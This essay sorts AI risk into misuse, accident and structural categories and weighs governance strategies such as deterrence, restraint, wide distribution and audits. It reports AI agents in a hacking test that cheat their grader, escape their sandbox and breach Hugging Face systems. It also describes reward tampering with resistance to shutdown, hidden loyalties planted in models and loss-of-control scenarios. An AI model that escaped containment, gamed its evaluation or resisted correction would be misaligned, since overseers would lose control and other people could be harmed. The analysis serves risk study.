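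In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed".

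The agents were trying to do well in the test. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the marking program also checked how they had found them. It didn't, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The intrusion was an accident because the agents did something OpenAI had not wanted.

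The Hugging Face breach was a partly avoidable accident. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious the agents' behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

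A victim may be unable to tell a deliberate intrusion from an accidental one. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A government that finds an intruder in the network that controls its missiles may feel that it cannot wait four days to learn whether the attack was deliberate.

### How a large accident might happen

In 2016, Karnofsky described accident risk as a problem with capable systems that pursue goals. Programmers may specify a goal that differs slightly from the one they have in mind, or the system may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. His example is a program that learns by collecting a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. If the program were capable enough and could act outside the game, it might tamper with the reward measurement to keep it at the maximum. It would then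 have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it.

Tests might miss such a fault, because a harmful action can look like a clever one, and some faults appear only in complicated real situations. OpenAI's agents showed a mild form of the problem when they tried to satisfy the marking program instead of doing the exercises.

Karnofsky thought only certain kinds of AI could cause a global catastrophe by accident. His rough impression was that such a catastrophe was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions, but he knew there was wide disagreement and thought he might change his mind within a year or so. The Hugging Face case supports his description of how systems go wrong, but it gives less reason to trust the precautions, since OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability and its isolation measures still failed.

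### A war that neither side wanted

AI can cause harm by changing incentives or the balance of power, even when no user is malicious and no system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

The railways of 1914 are one historical example. According to a well-known account of the First World War, armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Once one country had started, its neighbours could not safely wait to learn whether it was only defending itself. The trains ran as planned, and many of the decisions that led to war were defensive. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

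AI could create similar pressure by making nuclear forces easier to find, even if no AI were used in the fighting. Suppose two nuclear states both want peace. In a crisis, each expects to lose 100 if the other strikes first and 95 if it strikes first, because the other can retaliate. Striking first makes sense only for a state that is more than 95 per cent sure the other is about to attack. If both then acquire AI that can find most of the other's weapons, a state that strikes first might lose only 50, which would lower the threshold to 50 per cent. Each state also knows that the other's threshold has fallen, which makes an attack seem more likely.

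Replacing one of the two leaders with a calmer person would not help much, because the calmer leader would still face a frightened rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this situation to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the slide.

They also argue that structural pressure contributes to some harms that look like simple accidents. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A harm can therefore belong in the accident row of the table and still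 have structural causes.

### Other ways to sort the risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond roughly to misuse and accident, but systemic risks are much narrower than structural risk. Its two chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, which includes people's dependence on chatbots, and there is no separate chapter on wars that neither side wanted. These risks are closer to what Karnofsky called "other risks" in 2016. His main example was job losses from automation, which he expected to be gradual and less extreme than misuse or accidents.

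Bengio and colleagues' chapters on malicious use cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. State-backed hackers appear among the cyberattackers, but conquest and domestic repression have no separate chapters. The report concentrates on risks that arise from the most capable AI and leaves broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments. Its categories also overlap. The manipulation chapter falls under malicious use, but it covers companion apps that make people psychologically dependent without anyone intending it.

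NAVER, a South Korean internet company, divides AI risk into only two categories, loss of control and misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NAVER's definition of misuse, which covers hazardous biochemical weapons and any other use of AI systems "against their original purpose". That definition doesn't cover the main worry about states, because a dictator who orders a system for finding dissidents and then uses it to find them is using it for its original purpose.

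Loss of control is not always an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain that control. People might cause this by deliberately releasing a system that can act on its own, which is misuse if they intend harm. It might also happen gradually as AI gains more economic, cultural and governmental influence, which is closer to structural risk.

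### Hard cases

A hidden loyalty can look like a malfunction. Suppose the army orders its drones to protect a parliament, and they stay on the ground. This looks like a failure to the army, but if plotters secretly trained the drones to stay there, the drones are working as the plotters intended and the plotters are in control.

Investigators could find it hard to prove that an AI system's failures come from a hidden loyalty rather than ordinary faults. Suppose they initially believe that one such system in a hundred has a hidden loyalty, then find five failures in one system that all helped the same political party. If each ordinary fault had a 50 per cent chance of helping that party, all five would do so one time in 2^5, or 32. A disloyal system would help the party every time. The odds of a hidden loyalty therefore rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a probability of about 24 per cent. Ordinary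 faults are still the better guess, so plotters have reason to make early betrayals look like faults. An honest developer could also face a treason charge because of a bug.

A reckless government is hard to classify for a different reason. It might install an automatic air-defence system near a civilian flight path, although its engineers warn of a 10 per cent chance each year that the system will shoot down an airliner. If that happens a few years later, the government foresaw the deaths but did not want them, so this counts as an accident under the two questions.

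That answer becomes harder to accept as the probability rises. English criminal law lets a jury find that a killer intended a death if the killer knew it was virtually certain. By that standard, a jury could find that the government intended the deaths if their probability was 99.9 per cent, but not if it was 10 per cent. Yet even at 10 per cent the remedy resembles the one for misuse, because the engineers have already warned the government and somebody has to make it care about the warning.

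Martin would probably call this misuse, because *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses the word for catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions. He reserves "accident" for cases such as AI seizing power against its operators' wishes. His definition of misuse also includes much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk, such as unrest after AI replaces many workers.

A case moves from one row of the table to another when a ruler loses control of a system built for repression. Suppose he misuses the system to track and detain the regime's opponents. Years later he decides to release some of them, but the system classifies him as a threat to the regime and locks him out. The detentions that continue against his orders are an accident, though he is responsible for having built something that could do this.

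In *AI Governance*, Dafoe compares the problem of controlling AI with the much older political problem of controlling armies, companies and parties. Neither problem has a complete solution, as military coups show in the case of armies. He expects the two problems to "intertwine and compound" as AI becomes more capable and gives certain groups more power.

### Obedience

Obedient AI has fewer accidents but serves malicious operators better, and a simple formula shows when the first effect is larger. Let r be the chance that the system does what its operator wants, and m the share of operators who want to do serious harm. Let M be the harm from a successful misuse and A the harm from an accident. Then

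expected harm = m × r × M + (1 − r) × A

Better obedience reduces total expected harm if A is greater than m × M. In an invented example, a company has thousands of customers, 1 per cent of whom are malicious, M is 50 and A is 10. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts expected harm from 1.45 to about 0.6. If the only operator is instead a regime with an even chance of using the system for harm, M is 100 because the regime could do more damage than any customer, and A is still 10, the same improvement raises expected harm from 46 to 49.6.

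Obedience is therefore easier to defend in a product with many users, few of whom mean harm, and becomes harder to defend as control passes to fewer people with more power, as in the argument about states. The formula leaves out systems that refuse harmful orders, though the attackers in the espionage case got Claude to work for them even though it was such a system.

### Racing and the use of a lead

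Fear of a rival's misuse can make accidents more likely. Karnofsky warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, on autonomous weapons. Work knew these weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but he thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries used them to operate "at machine speed" and it fell behind as a result.

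Consider a developer that can spend several months testing its next model or use it at once. These numbers are also invented:

| | Tests first | Races |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disastrous accident | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that the rival gets ahead | 30% | 10% |
| Approximate chance of disaster if a rival in front has a 40% chance of misusing its position | 17% | 19% |
| Approximate chance of disaster if that figure is 60% | 23% | 21% |

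The chance of disaster is the chance of an accident plus the chance that the rival gets ahead and misuses its position. Suppose testing leaves a 5 per cent chance of an accident and a 30 per cent chance that the rival gets ahead. If the chance that the rival would then misuse its position is 40 per cent, the total is 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 per cent. Testing is safer than racing at that chance of misuse but not at 60 per cent, so the decision depends on a guess about the rival's intentions. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the developer, or its own government, will misuse the lead. People who distrust both sides equally have much less reason to favour racing.

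The rival can make the same calculation. If both decide to race, neither gets further ahead and both accept the higher risk of an accident. This is also a structural risk, because each side responds sensibly to the other and the result is worse for everyone. Dafoe adds that competition can erode anything that reduces speed or strength, including privacy and equality. A government that would prefer to limit its own surveillance might drop those limits if it thought they were holding back its AI.

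A developer with a lead can use each month of it either to test its model or to get further ahead. If it were seven months ahead, it could test for all seven without falling behind. If it tested for four, it would keep a three-month lead, which at a tenfold acceleration could open a gap of two and a quarter years of normal progress, compared with about five years if it didn't test at all. A developer with enough of a lead to be cautious also has enough to be tempted to dominate others.

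After the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs and strengthened its safeguards. It took these precautions after an accident, and a developer that believed a rival was close behind might have waited for a worse accident before doing the same.

### Which risk is larger

Few estimates compare the two risks, and those that do are weak. Martin draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely several kinds of AI catastrophe were. Going by the median answers, they assigned about 40 per cent of the probability to war, misuse and "other" catastrophes, and the rest to AI takeover scenarios.

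This does not mean misuse makes up 40 per cent of the danger. The category "other" accounted for 20 of those percentage points, and some answers under it described AI causing unintended damage while pursuing the goals people had given it, which is closer to accident. Medians for separate questions also need not add up to 100. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7.

Martin considers war the biggest threat among his misuse scenarios and rates a permanent, expanding totalitarian state as less plausible. He says these ratings are based on first impressions.

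*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay competition, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI means roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, such as extinction. The essay puts the chance at 5.7 per cent from loss of control and 6.0 per cent from all other AI-related causes.

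The calculation has three steps.

1. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46 per cent chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to an AI "failure-mode". Multiplying the two gives about 17 per cent.
2. Dividing by 65 per cent, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, gives 26 per cent.
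3. The essay assigns 35 per cent of these catastrophes to loss of control and 65 per cent to other causes. It judges that the unrecoverable ones make up 22 per cent of the total through loss of control and 23 per cent through other causes. Multiplying each by 26 per cent gives 5.7 and 6.0.

The near tie depends on the judgements in the last step, which imply that about 63 per cent of loss-of-control catastrophes would be unrecoverable, compared with 35 per cent of the others. If those rates stayed the same but loss of control caused 45 per cent of catastrophes instead of 35, the final figures would be about 7.4 per cent for loss of control and 5.1 per cent for the others. The inputs are single numbers without ranges, and the essay warns that proper ranges might overturn its conclusion.

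The starting figures are also uncertain. Nobody knows how the Metaculus users reached them, and some may not have counted a war fought with perfectly obedient AI as a "failure-mode". Dividing by 65 per cent also assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 would happen in a world where AGI had arrived by 2070. An error in the starting figures or in this assumption would change both final figures by the same proportion, so it would not affect the comparison between them.

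Some of the essay's other causes are not misuse, such as wars that nobody wants but that AI makes more likely. Mixed cases all count as loss of control, so a nuclear war that resulted partly from a power-seeking AI's interference would be included even if a human leader had chosen to start it. Neither the survey nor the essay covers smaller harms, such as a dictator using AI to rule one country for thirty years without causing deaths on a global scale.

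## Ways to keep a lead from being misused

The main proposals for relations between states differ over who should have the most capable AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei want democracies to get it first. Another proposal relies on each great power to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. Supporters of mutual restraint want nobody to build it until people know how to control it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants it to be as widely available as possible. Only his proposal does much to protect people from their own government, so checks inside each country matter too.

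### A lead held by democracies

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence in a government-directed project, with security tight enough to keep it from China. A comfortable lead would let them slow down when a safety problem appeared. They could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for a promise not to build superintelligence themselves.

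Amodei made a similar case in 2024, saying he wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he kept that aim but set limits on it. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and should never use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

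The plan works only if the coalition stays ahead and its members remain democracies once they have such power. Chip controls are the main tool for staying ahead. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of them while it developed its own, and guessed that China was many years behind. Restricted chips may also reach China despite the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply them.

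Ensuring that a country stays democratic is harder, because it keeps the technology but changes its government every few years. If each newly elected government had a 5 per cent chance of using AI to stay in power permanently, the chance that one would do so over six elections would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95^6).

Rivals may also refuse to wait and see how the coalition behaves. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's dominance at the end of the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to fear for their security.

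### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on one state winning the AI race. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, a state has little reason to try to build AI that would let it dominate the others, because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres.

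Rivals have as much to fear from a superintelligence that escapes control as from one that obeys its owner, so they have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

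Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals being able to spot a dangerous project in time and damage it easily. If they have a 60 per cent chance of noticing it and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project has a 58 per cent chance of surviving. An ambitious leader might accept those odds. Rivals also have to worry about retaliation for sabotage, especially from a nuclear power.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI improves in small steps, whereas a nuclear test is a single event. States that set the threshold low will attack ordinary commercial projects, while those that set it high may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of threshold among what they call "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a nervous government could mistake a software fault for an attack.

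Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others without cancelling that deterrent. The threat of sabotage is most believable against a strategic monopoly. A great power is much less likely to risk war over another's drones that could overrun a small neighbour, or over its system for watching its own citizens.

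### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat of attack as a reason not to race at all. They work out what else follows from the assumptions of people who favour a race, without disputing whether superintelligence is near or would be decisive.

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states know this and want above all to survive.
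2. To be decisive, the advantage has to arrive suddenly and undermine nuclear deterrence. If it came gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere.
3. The rivals of the leading state can see this too, so they have reason to attack its project before it is finished.
4. An AI system that could defeat every army and every other AI system would have to improve extremely fast. Its developers would have little time to learn to control it, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe.
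5. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.
6. A state has to survive all three dangers to win, so informed states should prefer that nobody builds it.

A state with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each danger would have only a 51 per cent chance of surviving all three.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its project, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Theft creates a further problem, because a rival that can steal the work will keep up and make the lead worth little, while one that can't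 has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think that states deciding whether to race face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. People who favour racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual way, their published table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument works only if the state that races gets the 2.

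With that correction, let p be the chance that the rival holds back. A state should hold back if

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

An 11 per cent chance that the rival is honest would be enough, so inspections could be far from perfect. But another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, the United States builds its own. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and the danger at home, and if those raised the total risk of building to 30 per cent, 70 per cent trust would be enough.

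Holding back therefore still depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control is easiest when military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart and the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet.

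This could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or do it with less computing. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed computing limit would achieve 243 times as much after five years (3^5), so a treaty would have to keep lowering the limit.

In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that starts from this practical problem. They want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could then agree on a halt. The advantage is that a country can help build the switch before deciding to use it. But the plan still needs the United States and China to accept limits they could not easily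 escape. Katzke and Futerman themselves consider political will a bigger obstacle than inspection.

### If the advantage is only moderate

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is much weaker if AI gives its owner a useful but not decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might spread gradually, letting other states keep rough military parity, and they don't claim that their argument covers that case. They add that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence.

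Keeping a country's lead moderate gives its rivals less reason to start a war, and slower progress gives developers more time to find faults. But a moderate lead hardly changes the danger at home, and the leading country could still conquer countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor strong allies.

The state's incentives also change. The first two rows of this table use Katzke and Futerman's corrected payoffs, and the last two are invented. Each number is the state's payoff.

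| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, decisive advantage | 10 | 0 |
| Race, decisive advantage | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back, moderate advantage | 10 | 7 |
| Race, moderate advantage | 12 | 8 |

With a moderate advantage, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would need penalties for cheating, or a long relationship in which cheaters lose future benefits. But failure would also do less harm, since both states get 8 instead of 1 if they both race.

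Governments don't know in advance whether the advantage will be decisive, so let x be the chance that it is. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 2x + 12 × (1 − x), which is less than the 10 from also holding back once x is above 20 per cent. So even a state that thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely may have reason to hold back, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. The present American lead of about seven months suggests a moderate advantage, unless AI speeds up research far more than tenfold.

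### Wide distribution

Barak argues for sharing AI widely in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He works at Harvard and OpenAI but writes there in a personal capacity. He worries most about a small group controlling everyone else. If the press, opposition parties, courts and ordinary citizens all have strong AI, no government or company has it to itself. He would still restrict some uses, but only to address specific, measurable risks.

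This strategy depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. Barak expects that to be true of hacking in the long run. AI makes it cheap to find and fix faults in software, and it could give hospitals and city halls the round-the-clock security they can't afford now. He is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker still has to obtain materials and make the weapon without getting caught, but information may be a larger part of the problem than it is for nuclear weapons. He thinks refusals by AI models only delay attackers, and that governments should use the time to prepare vaccines, detect outbreaks early and screen DNA orders.

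He also thinks monitoring can deter people whom refusals would not. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose if a model refuses a request, but much more if the company discovers the plan. This deterrent works only when a company runs the model, because nobody monitors an open-weight model on the officer's own computer.

Groups that are given a model still need chips to run it, and Barak recognises that unequal access to computing could make political power unequal too. A newspaper might run a hundred copies of a model to investigate a ministry that runs a million. Wide distribution also does little to help a small country facing a larger one with more factories and drones.

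### Checks inside a country

The simplest domestic check is to ensure that several organisations have AI of similar quality. Competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already provides some of this check incidentally, but not for models that a company uses internally before release. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose that companies share powerful capabilities with several outside bodies. Barak particularly wants legislatures and courts to have strong models, because they have been slower than the executive to adopt AI.

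A model inside a company or ministry would be harder to misuse if every instruction were logged, including those from the chief executive or the minister, and someone outside their control read the logs. Many organisations keep logs for ordinary security, but independent review of how leaders use their strongest models is mostly a proposal. Barak suggests using AI for the review, because it can read far more documents than a person and its operators can erase its memory afterwards. A watchdog might therefore see secrets that no government would show a human inspector. Somebody would still have to choose the AI reviewer and check that it was honest.

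Researchers have studied how to test AI models for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its parameters or training data, failed. An outside auditor with no more access than a customer might therefore miss a hidden loyalty. The experiment also had a known answer, whereas a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find.

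Some companies also give their models rules against helping anyone take power illegitimately, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. Barak likes the intention but thinks the approach will fail if people rely on it. A model in a secret facility has information about only a small part of what is happening, so it may not recognise a plot. Armed forces will want predictable systems that rarely refuse. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build models that decide for themselves when to leak state secrets.

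That last objection is much stronger against leaking than against refusing. A soldier can refuse to fire on a parliament without exposing the general, and a model could likewise decline an order without contacting anyone. But Barak's point about limited information still applies. Plotters could divide a coup into tasks that each look harmless, so no single copy of the model would see anything to refuse.

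Existing legal limits on state surveillance and automated force have large gaps. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, although it allows exceptions and doesn't apply to military or national security uses. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops soldiers from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president get around it. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress.

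Barak argues that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, such as working out who wrote an anonymous message or automatically making serious decisions about millions of people. A useful law would require a named official to approve each order for armed machines to act inside the country, and would let a court stop the machines. This is only an idea for now, and it would protect people only if the machines obeyed the court.

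### What binds whom in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four safeguards the companies promised:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
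- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could still face legal action.

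The signatories agreed to deadlines for their promises when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The next day, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary.

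The accord's controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they should not. These risks mainly involve accidents and misuse by customers. The controls would not stop an administration from asking a company to help it against political opponents, and the officials who follow up on the accord are part of the administration.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with this access might find things that a customer could not, but both pledges are voluntary, and either company could drop its own without anyone's permission.

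The United States and China also agreed in September to talk regularly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November, and CBS News covered the planned safety channel in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A working alert channel could be valuable after an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, if the country responsible found out in time and admitted it.

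Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer and reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control. Neither account describes any inspection. The agreement might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would still allow a leader to order a surprise attack.

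A broader treaty looks unlikely for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same summit.

Illinois has gone further than the companies' promises by making safety audits a legal requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would create national rules for the most advanced models, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand.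 If either version passes, Illinois' law could lose its force under the first or survive alongside a federal law under the second.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on advanced models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

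### Why central control can raise one risk while lowering another

Putting the best AI in fewer hands makes it harder to steal and easier to supervise, but it also means that fewer people have to agree before someone uses it to take power. To compare the two effects, suppose each organisation with access has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting the model leak to terrorists. Suppose a ruler who wants to seize power needs the help of every organisation, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing.

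| Organisations with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that all help the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.001% |

Going from one organisation to three adds four percentage points to the risk of a leak and removes nearly all the risk of a takeover. Going from three to five adds almost as much leak risk for little extra protection. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few holders may be better than one or a thousand. The holders have to be independent of each other, though, so three companies that take orders from the same president count as one.

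Central control can also increase the danger from other states. Barak imagines that terrorists use AI in a serious attack and the American government responds by withholding new models from the public, so that only the developers and the security services can use the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, China starts a secret programme, and one side eventually believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first. The restriction may have stopped a second terrorist attack, but it also removed much of the public evidence each government could have used to judge the other. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security tends to gather a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

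Governments can avoid some of this conflict by controlling how developers build AI without reserving its use for themselves. They could limit the largest training runs and still let many people use existing models. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combines controls on development with open research and wide access. He still warns that inspectors with enough power to enforce a pause could misuse that power, and that a pause might protect the companies already ahead.

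In the table below, "small groups" includes terrorists and company insiders who want to seize power. The entries are judgements about the likely direction of each effect.

| Measure | Misuse by states | Misuse by small groups | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead held by democracies | Lower from rivals, higher if the leader's own government abuses it | Lower from terrorists, higher from insiders | Lower if the leader spends its lead on testing, higher if it races |
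| Threat of sabotage | Lower abroad, little change at home | Little change | Lower if projects slow down, higher if states mistake faults for attacks |
| Verified mutual restraint | Lower while it lasts, though existing AI remains usable | Lower | Lower |
| Wide distribution | Lower at home, higher from states that could not build the AI themselves | Higher from terrorists, lower from insiders | More small ones, but more people to notice them |
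| Several holders of access | Lower if the holders are independent | Lower from insiders, slightly higher from thieves | Mixed, because there are more places for mistakes and more people checking |
| Logging and outside audit | Lower if the government can't control the auditors | Lower | Lower |
| Tests for hidden loyalties | Slightly lower, since a ruler can demand open loyalty | Lower from insiders | Lower, because they may also find aims that nobody intended |
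| Model rules against power grabs | Lower until a government obtains a model without them | Lower | Mixed, because a model may wrongly refuse a lawful order |
| Legal limits on surveillance and automated force | Lower where courts can enforce them | Little change | Lower if a person must approve the use of force |
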